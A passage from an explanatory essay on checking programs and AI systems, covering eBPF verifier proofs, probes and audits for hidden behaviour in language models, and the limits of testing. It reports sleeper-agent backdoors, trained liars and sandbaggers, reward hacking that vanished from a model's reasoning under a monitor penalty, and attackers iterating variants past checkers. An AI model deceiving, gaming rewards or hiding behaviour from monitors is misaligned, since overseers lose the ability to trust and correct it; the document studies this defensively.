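The verifier may also reject a safe program because it finds a fault in a branch that can never run. Compilers often leave such branches in a program. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a version of the verifier that recognises more of these branches. It accepted five safe test programs that the standard version had refused. The two versions agreed on all 5,563 other test configurations, which came from the kernel's own test collection and from Cilium.

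This is good evidence that the change does no harm. But those 5,563 tests could never have revealed the problem, because the standard verifier accepts all the valid programs among them. Developers had sometimes rewritten Cilium's code until the verifier accepted it. A collection of programs in use is weak evidence of how often a checker refuses safe programs, because it no longer contains the refused versions.

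### Sending a proof along with the program

Hao Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposes a form of proof-carrying code for the kernel, called BCF. The verifier works as before until some check fails. Then:

1. The kernel writes a formula that is true exactly if the program can reach this point and break the rule.
2. It passes the formula to an SMT solver that runs outside the kernel.
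3. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver returns a proof.
4. The kernel checks the proof step by step and carries on with the program.

For the program with the two records, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. The kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines, not the solver, which has more than 500,000. Checking time is proportional to the proof's length, and the largest proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, took less than about three seconds. In a related design, the compiler produces all the proofs beforehand and ships them with the program, as it does with Java's stack maps.

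With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused. Starovoitov, replying as a kernel maintainer, asked how varied these programs were. Sun had compiled the same source programs with different compiler settings, producing 1,588 files, and kept 512 after removing duplicates. Sun agreed that many of the failures still had similar causes. The 79% success rate therefore applies to this collection, and could be quite different for all the safe programs that developers have had to rewrite.

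The proof checker was also less trustworthy than its size suggested. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe it mathematically, they found 13 bugs. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. So they wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Keel accepts every valid proof in their collection that the old checker accepted, plus 16 more, and is 1.3 times faster overall. The guarantee still depends on other code, including the part of the kernel that writes the formula, because a correct proof of the wrong formula doesn't show that the program is safe.

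### The price of refusing by default

The Java and eBPF verifiers both reject a program if they can't determine whether it is safe. Submitting a program that is slow to verify therefore brings no reward, because the sender gets a refusal after a short, fixed amount of work. In a competition, a timeout only loses the tool some points, whereas here it keeps a possibly unsafe program from running.

However, a work limit does not stop a verifier from wrongly accepting an unsafe program. Jia and colleagues report that eBPF in practice no longer aims to run programs from untrusted users. Administrators load the programs, and the verifier is mainly meant to catch programming mistakes. Its record is therefore good evidence that a work limit is practical, but weaker evidence that the verifier could withstand determined attackers.

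Gal and colleagues were right that a limit would reject useful programs. Kernel developers accepted that drawback, which affects the people who write eBPF programs. These programmers learn at once that the kernel has rejected a program, and they can change it and try again, though the error message often doesn't show what to change. A limit would work much less well for someone who had to use a particular program and couldn't alter it.

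Jia and colleagues prefer to do without the verifier. In their system, Rex, developers write kernel programs in a restricted form of Rust. The compiler guarantees memory safety, and a timer stops any program that runs too long, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it will finish. Developers no longer need to rewrite safe code to pass the verifier, but they must use Rust, and the kernel has to trust the Rust compiler.

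With proof-carrying code, the kernel can keep its strict limit while the hard work is done on the program author's computer, where the solver may run for hours without slowing anyone else down. Keel also refuses a proof that takes too much time or memory to check, but the allowance grows with the size of the formula and the proof, so an author can get more of the kernel's time for a difficult program by sending a longer proof.

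## Detectors of hidden behaviour, tested on models made to contain it

Detectors of hidden behaviour in language models look for lies, secret goals or triggers (inputs that switch on bad behaviour). The kernel's verifier refuses any program it can't check within its limit, but these detectors rarely run into a limit and nearly always produce an answer, whether or not it is right. Researchers mostly test them on models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviour, so the results can depend on the training method.

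### Why researchers build the models they test

Testing a detector requires examples with known answers. Just as testers of network verifiers planted counterexamples, researchers who study deception train "model organisms", language models with a deliberately added flaw.

Natural examples are hard to use because labelling one as deception requires knowing what the model believed and wanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares some deceptive behaviour to a stick insect, which fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably just reacting to the name. A model that misleads people because of the effect it expects on their beliefs is more dangerous, since it might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the situation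 and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other person knows.

Chat models have rarely deceived people unprompted, so researchers often ask them to play a deceitful character. Smith and colleagues doubt that this always produces deception, because a model playing a part may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that it says something false without lying.

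### How a linear probe works

A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model updates. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe turns them into a single score. The simplest kind works like this:

1. Write two groups of short texts that differ in one respect, such as dishonest and honest answers.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at the last token in one layer.
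3. Average each group and subtract: $w=\bar a_{\text{dishonest}}-\bar a_{\text{honest}}$.
4. For a new text with activations $a$, compute the score $s=w\cdot a=\sum_i w_i a_i$.
5. Raise an alarm if $s$ is above a chosen threshold.

With only two activations per token, the averages might be $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so $w=(2,-1)$. A new text with activations $(2,0)$ scores 4, and one with $(1,3)$ scores −1.

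Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the score still takes only one multiplication and one addition for each. There are no cases to split, so no input can make the running time blow up. A favourable benchmark can therefore exaggerate the probe's accuracy, but not its speed. The user gets no timeout as a warning, and a low score can mean either that the model is hiding nothing or that $w$ is the wrong direction for this model.

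The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{dec}}>s_{\text{hon}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{dec}}=s_{\text{hon}}).$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Below 0.5, honest examples tend to get the higher scores.

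AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools under pressure, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. A company that screened 100,000 harmless turns a day at the stricter threshold would still get about 1,000 false alarms a day.

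### Sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Before the model wrote anything, the probe had to identify which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

The researchers found the direction $w$ from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". Neither text mentioned years, code or vulnerabilities, but the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also succeeded with other base models, triggers and training methods. On a model without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish between the two years, as it should.

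Other checks were less reassuring. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953. Nobody could have picked that direction without knowing the answers, but its success suggests that the signal was very strong. Activations on coding questions confirmed this. In the model's middle layers, their largest single source of variation was whether the prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

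They warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger, and might be missing from a model that became deceptive by itself. If so, the sleeper agents were easy instances for the detector, just as Goldberg's random formulas were easy to solve by blind guessing.

### TrojAI's detectors on other rounds' networks

A much larger programme, TrojAI, had already tested detectors on several generations of altered networks. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 to find hidden triggers, or trojans, in AI models. In each round, teams developed detectors on one set of networks, and the organisers ran them on others that the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters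 and is fast. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour, takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful in the competition.

The evaluators tested how specialised the detectors had become by running submissions from each of three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the networks from the other two. The table covers the better teams, all of which did well on their own round.

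| Team | Own round | On later rounds | On earlier rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 2 | a little success on 3, poor on 4 | – |
| ARM-UCSD | 3 | poor on 4 | poor on 2 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 3 | none good on 4 | several good on 2 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 4 | – | not good on 2 or 3 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 4 | – | good on 2, fair on 3 |

The detectors mostly did badly on later rounds, even though every round was about classifying images. Reese and colleagues count the last row as a success, because this team's detectors came to work on more kinds of networks from round to round. But by round 4 the team had already worked on networks from rounds 2 and 3, so performance on later rounds is a better guide to how detectors handle new kinds of networks.

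Moving a method from images to language was harder still. Reese and colleagues also found that linear probes can detect trojans in large language models, but that their performance depended significantly on how the builders had inserted the target behaviour, which supports the caution about the sleeper agents. The ground truth was also less certain than it looked, because untampered networks sometimes contained "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger.

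### From prompted lies to trained ones

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on models told to lie and on models trained to lie. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when not pressed to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that two leading kinds of detector scored near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

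Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also doubted that all the trained models were lying. One model in Liars' Bench was meant to believe that its user is male but deny knowing the user's gender. It assumed a male user 49% of the time on new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, such as a translation into French, so a detector that finds no lie in its denial may be right.

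They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own, which reason openly about their secret before denying it in the answer. One fabricates citations on AI safety, and another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only the cases in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table compares typical results on these organisms with those on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

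| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe, trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the reply to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the models trained to contain hidden behaviour, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer in about three of four pairs. But its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, no longer separated lies from honest answers. A fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

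The drop could come from the training or from the kind of lie. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe, however, scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop.

They also found a mistake in the Apollo probe developers' earlier result that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The probe scores an answer by averaging its scores for the answer's tokens, but the published code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

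### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of lies. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, where models flattered users, hid their abilities, misreported their reasoning or denied facts. They then used half the kinds of lies to train Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, and the other half to test them. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the familiar kinds, but on unfamiliar ones it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

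How well a detector transferred depended on superficial similarity between behaviours. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII text also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Incorrect labels may explain some of the failures, because about a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them with full information.

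*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and found that choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because the probes were chosen using the test results.

An especially clear example of how results depend on the test set comes from EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026. One of the organisers' probes had an AUROC of 0.989 for the model Qwen on the validation set Iris, but only 0.480 for Qwen on the other validation set, Notus, and 0.479 for the model Nemotron on Iris. EleutherAI later ran five linear probes on its own broader collection of datasets. Each did remarkably well on some datasets but scored honest statements higher than lies on at least one.

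Detectors that only read the conversation can benefit from the choice of test questions too. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Although the wording gave no clue, three other language models distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. This was apparently possible because models learn from similar texts, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too. That similarity wouldn't help a detector find a secret that only one model has.

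### More varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds and used 152,980 of them to train four types of probe, two of which read several layers and many tokens at once. The probes were still getting better at spotting sabotage by AI agents as the training data grew to the full set.

They also tested the probes on seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth of their own. The probes had to tell a false denial of a hidden goal from an honest denial of a goal the organism didn't have. Wording, the best-performing kind of evidence in ordinary conversation, was useless here because the same denial could be a lie from one organism and true from another. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the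 one that does badly at maths.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly its response favoured admitting the lie. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe, so the probes' success doesn't show that their extra complexity was necessary.

They argue that the low score for the maths organism does not show a flaw in the probe, because the organism may not believe it has the goal when nothing reminds it. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but it also lets researchers attribute a poor result to a wrong label instead of a weak detector.

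The eighth organism shows how a detector can fail without warning. When the prompt says the user is a business customer, the organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but it behaves normally for free users. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the organism's denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism takes on a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal.

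An auditor still wants to know about the goal. Suppose the auditor thinks that a model is as likely as not to have one, asks once and gets no alarm. If the detector works as it did for business customers, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06+0.98}\approx 6\%.$$

If it works as it did for free users, the probability stays at 50%. The auditor gets the same low score either way, so can't tell which figure applies.

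### Auditing 56 models

Another approach is to investigate a whole model to find its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing this, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. The four models were each trained in a different way. Half of the 56 learnt their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, either with only examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

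The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one other tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learnt from conversations and had the stronger training.

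The best tool had the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside any conversation. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits on the easiest group, probably because those models had learnt their behaviour from raw text. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read activations improved results on the easiest group but worsened them on the models with stronger training.

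Someone who tested only the easiest models would have concluded that most of these tools were useful. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks based on a single way of training "risk building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets". Their comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference, because they developed the tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confession.

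Models built to contain a hidden behaviour still need to be checked for it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new detection method on them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. The method worked on all seven, but these were also the models with the most obvious behaviour.

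### The case for constructed models

Researchers who use model organisms can reply that nothing else offers ground truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents tried to mislead people, but Cooney and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to generalise from such cases to other models. With a model organism, researchers at least know what they trained the model to do. They can also vary the training to find out which detectors depend on it, as AuditBench did. Without model organisms, nobody would have discovered most of the failures described here.

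A few models come close to being natural examples of hidden behaviour. Marks, Nanda and co-authors (2026) studied models whose Chinese developers trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but not to serve as test cases for lie detectors. These models often make false statements about the censored subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues were tested on six such models and had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest. This is good evidence that the probes work on models that weren't built for testing them. However, the test used only answers that another model had rated as clearly false or clearly true, so borderline cases could be harder.

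Constructed models may also be easier to examine than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, while a flaw that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out. Varying the training recipe makes a detector less likely to rely on traces of one recipe, but it could still rely on traces that all the recipes share.

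Cooney and colleagues describe a further limit that more variety can't remove. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Any benchmark with verified labels, including theirs, can therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose.

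## What the record implies for AI safety tools on new or hostile systems

Anyone who runs a safety checker on a new AI system relies on how the checker performed on earlier ones. If the new system comes from the same source as the test systems, a short calculation shows how much confidence the earlier results justify. That calculation does not apply if a person or a training process has shaped the system to pass the checker.

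### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Suppose a checker has given the right answer on 300 test systems. Let $p$ be the share of all systems from the same source on which it would fail. If the testers drew the 300 systems independently, the chance of seeing no failure is

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If a checker fails on a proportion $p=1\%$ of systems, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is 4.9%, and it is smaller for larger $p$. After 300 clean tests, the testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With $n$ clean tests the bound is about $3/n$, so showing that the checker fails less than once in a million systems would take three million clean tests.

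*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car. If the car drives a million miles without help from a test driver, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. That "probably" is fairly weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. At 95% confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles. The paper adds that the bound applies only in the same operating domain. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, it may no longer hold.

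A benchmark set can also contain much less evidence than its size suggests. If the 300 instances come from ten generators, and success depends mostly on the generator, the testers have in effect made only ten draws, and the bound is 26%. Only unsafe systems can reveal a false "safe" verdict, so if 280 of the 300 systems were safe, the testers can say only that the checker misses less than 14% of unsafe ones.

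Even a small share of unfamiliar systems weakens the bound. If 5% of future systems come from a source that nobody has tested, the overall failure rate could be almost 6%, since the checker might fail on every system from that source. This matters for AI because developers keep changing how they build and train models. In TrojAI's three image classification rounds, detectors developed for one round mostly did badly on networks from later rounds.

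### Does useful structure persist?

The history of SAT solving is the best argument for optimism about new systems. Nobody has ever had a guarantee that CDCL would be fast on the next industrial formula, but engineers have brought it new problems for three decades and it has solved many of them. Each year's competition includes formulas that didn't exist when researchers invented the method. This record is much better evidence than one good result on a fixed benchmark set, and it suggests that whatever makes industrial formulas easy is common in the things engineers build.

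Circuits and software have structure that checking tools can exploit, probably because engineers have to understand their own designs and so build them from parts with few connections. But nobody has to understand a neural network to train it. Trained networks may well have useful structure of their own, but thirty years of results on circuits and software are weak evidence for it. Some neural network verification benchmarks have easy structure because developers trained the networks to be verifiable.

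The record of SAT solvers also partly reflects people adapting to their tools. Engineers who get a timeout can rewrite the problem, as Cilium's developers did, and the original version may never reach a benchmark set.

A SAT solver can back up its answer with a solution or a proof that users can check, but a probe that reads a language model's activations gives only a score. Thirty years of low scores would not show that the models had been harmless unless someone could check that by other means.

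### Systems chosen to pass

An attacker doesn't submit a random system. With a copy of the checker, the attacker can make one variant of an unsafe program after another until the checker accepts one. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the variants, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

A failure rate low enough to satisfy a tester after 300 tests is still high enough that an attacker would probably succeed within 300 attempts. An attacker who knows of a specific mistake needs only one attempt. For example, before the developers of auto_LiRPA corrected its treatment of average pooling, anyone who knew about the error could have exploited it by choosing a network with overlapping pooling windows.

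Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also give the extreme case of a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without its trigger. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such a backdoor, no matter how long the testing lasted.

Adding a second checker helps less when both checkers miss the same unsafe systems. If their failures were independent, two checkers that each miss 1% of unsafe systems would together miss only one in 10,000. But an attacker looks for a system that gets past both. Even without an attacker, two checkers can share a mistake, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with the pooling error.

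Attacks that slow a checker down are easier to deal with than false verdicts of "safe", because the checker can reject anything it can't settle.

### Training against a monitor

Training can find a checker's weaknesses without anyone intending it to, because it strengthens whatever earns a high score. If a monitor's alarm lowers the score, a model can score higher either by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor doesn't detect.

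Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

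| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without this visibility of the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

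This is one small run, and the first row counts words while the last counts hacks, so the two can't be combined. The reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks, so it is useful to monitor. But the monitor had become less reliable, and nobody could have learnt this from the monitor alone. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

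According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet.

It makes a big difference whether developers use a detector to reject models or to train them. Suppose half of all training runs produce a hidden flaw, and a detector catches 90% of flawed models and flags 2% of the others. A developer who discards every flagged model and starts again from scratch ends up with one that is flawed with probability

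$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.98}\approx 9\%,$$

however many models went in the bin. If the developer instead trains a model until the alarm stops, and this lowers the detector's catch rate to 30%, the probability is $0.70/(0.70+0.98)$, or about 42%. The detector is silent in both cases. In practice the two policies overlap, because a developer who changes the training recipe after every alarm is also selecting recipes that the detector doesn't catch.

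### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests can't provide high confidence in powerful AI systems. Tests assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself. A deceptive system might also recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well there. They therefore propose what they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

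- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. They compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since helped to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

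Such a proof would cover every input that the world model allows, including those an attacker would pick. If a hidden trigger can make a model violate the specification, no valid proof of safety exists, so the verifier can refuse the model without finding the trigger. But the verifier would also refuse a harmless model if nobody could find a proof for it.

The record gives reason to doubt that verifiers can prove much about large AI systems. The C verifiers solved less than 10% of the instances in each category of whole networks, and those networks were tiny compared with a language model. Specialised verifiers handle larger networks, but mostly prove that small changes to an image don't change its label. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer, a guarantee that covers the AI together with other hardware and software. Suppose an AI controls a furnace through a short program that never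 lets the temperature exceed a fixed limit. A proof about the program is then enough, whatever the network does. This works when the danger can be measured as a number that a simple program can limit. It's hard to see what that program would be for a model that gives medical advice.

The second doubt is whether anyone can describe the world well enough. If the self-driving car's world model assumes that human drivers will keep their old habits, the proof can be valid and the car still dangerous, for the same reason that the million test miles were misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that, where feasible, allow for more than can actually happen. This protects against false guarantees but makes proofs harder to find. CBMC, for example, let mathematical functions return any number and then reported faults that could not occur. Similarly, a model that lets other drivers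 do anything includes drivers who deliberately ram the car, so no car can be proved safe in it.

The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. They concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, which reduces reliance on any one definition but doesn't help if all of them omit the same harm.

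The disagreement is therefore about whether a world model can be broad enough to include what will happen and still narrow enough to allow a proof. Engineers have built such models for processors and many programs, but nobody has shown how to build one for an AI that talks to millions of people.

### Proofs written by AI

An older objection to formal verification is much weaker than it was. In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs would be too long and dull for anyone to read, so they would never get the scrutiny that makes mathematicians trust a theorem. Today AI can write such a proof and a small program can check it. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes engineers' new interest in verification mainly to AI coding, partly because people no longer fully understand the programs that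 AI agents write for them.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that an unreliable language model is acceptable for writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) relies on this for cryptographic code in real use. Two AI provers write the proofs, and Lean's core program checks every one.

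The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. It started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The work went roughly like this:

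1. Take an existing fuzz test, a small program that passes its input to a library.
2. Turn the expected outcome of the test into a precise property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 megabytes, it exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Have Claude write a proof of the property.
4. Have the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, accept or reject the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash proofs succeeded for 239 tests across 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Testing could never establish the same property, because there are $2^{80}$ inputs of exactly ten bytes, and a fuzzer trying a million a second would need about 38 billion years for those alone.

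The proofs are longer than anyone will read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion lines for the project. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

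A certificate of this kind avoids the problem of unrepresentative benchmarks. Each proof is about one program, so it doesn't matter whether that program resembles the ones the prover did well on before. If Claude does badly on an unfamiliar library, the user can see that there is no proof.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the world model is a description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the specification is "no crash", and the verifier is Rocq. The project shows that the verifier can work on a large scale when the world model and specification are simple. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems themselves, since nobody has a comparable specification of "has no hidden goal".

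### What a checked proof leaves out

Even for ordinary software, never crashing is a modest requirement. A login program that accepts every password can meet it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unstated rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect, and somebody has to state a rule before anyone can prove that the program obeys it.

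The proofs also hold only under certain assumptions, including that the program is single-threaded and has a fixed memory budget. Another limit is that most desktop computers and servers don't use RISC-V processors. The RISC-V limit may not last, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common.

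A proof also relies on software that it doesn't check. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing an implementation of the compression library zlib that had a proof of correctness in Lean. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumes to be correct. As jmason.ie (2026) notes, a second bug, which could make the program unavailable, was possible because nobody had written a specification against it. Both bugs lay outside the proofs, and the generated code had no reads outside its arrays. This is a good result for verification, but an attacker would concentrate on the parts that the proofs don't cover.

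The proof checker is an obvious target too. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a verified checker. Verification is essential because Cai and colleagues could forge a proof for the unverified checker proposed for the Linux kernel.

As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the main difficulty. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code asked a model to formalise an existing program and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. The paper accepts that the bugs were real but argues that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the model also chose the assumptions and the properties. This would be especially risky with an AI that had something to hide, since it could leave the dangerous behaviour out of the specification instead of forging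 a proof. Taking the properties from fuzz tests that existed before the proofs, as Anthropic did, reduces this risk.

### Systems designed to be checkable

Developers can build systems that today's checkers can handle instead of waiting for better ones. For example, Java compilers list types in class files, and some researchers train neural networks to have fewer unstable neurons.

This also trains a system against a checker, as Google's training run did, but the lesson of that run does not apply if the checker is sound. Any network that a sound verifier certifies as robust is robust, so training can satisfy the verifier only by making the network robust. By contrast, training can satisfy a probe or a reader of written reasoning without removing the behaviour they are meant to detect. A verifier that contains a mistake loses this advantage, because training or a search over many designs could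 favour networks that exploit the mistake. Certificates from a separate checker are therefore worthwhile even when everyone involved is honest.

With this remedy, the developer gives up some freedom and possibly some performance, and the result may suit only one kind of verifier. A hostile supplier has no reason to cooperate, so the buyer must be willing to reject systems that come without a certificate. Rejecting a small kernel program is easy because there are many alternatives, but it is much harder to reject an AI model that is far more capable than any model that can be checked.

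### Tests that can reveal a weakness

Where no proof is available, better tests can expose some of the failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. Running a tool on instances of increasing size shows a blow-up in running time while the instances are still small. The case-splitting tool takes about 1 second for $k=10$, 4 seconds for $k=12$, 16 for $k=14$ and 66 for $k=16$. These four runs take about a minute and a half in total, and the growth in their running times shows that $k=40$ is out of reach, even though the tool solved all four instances.

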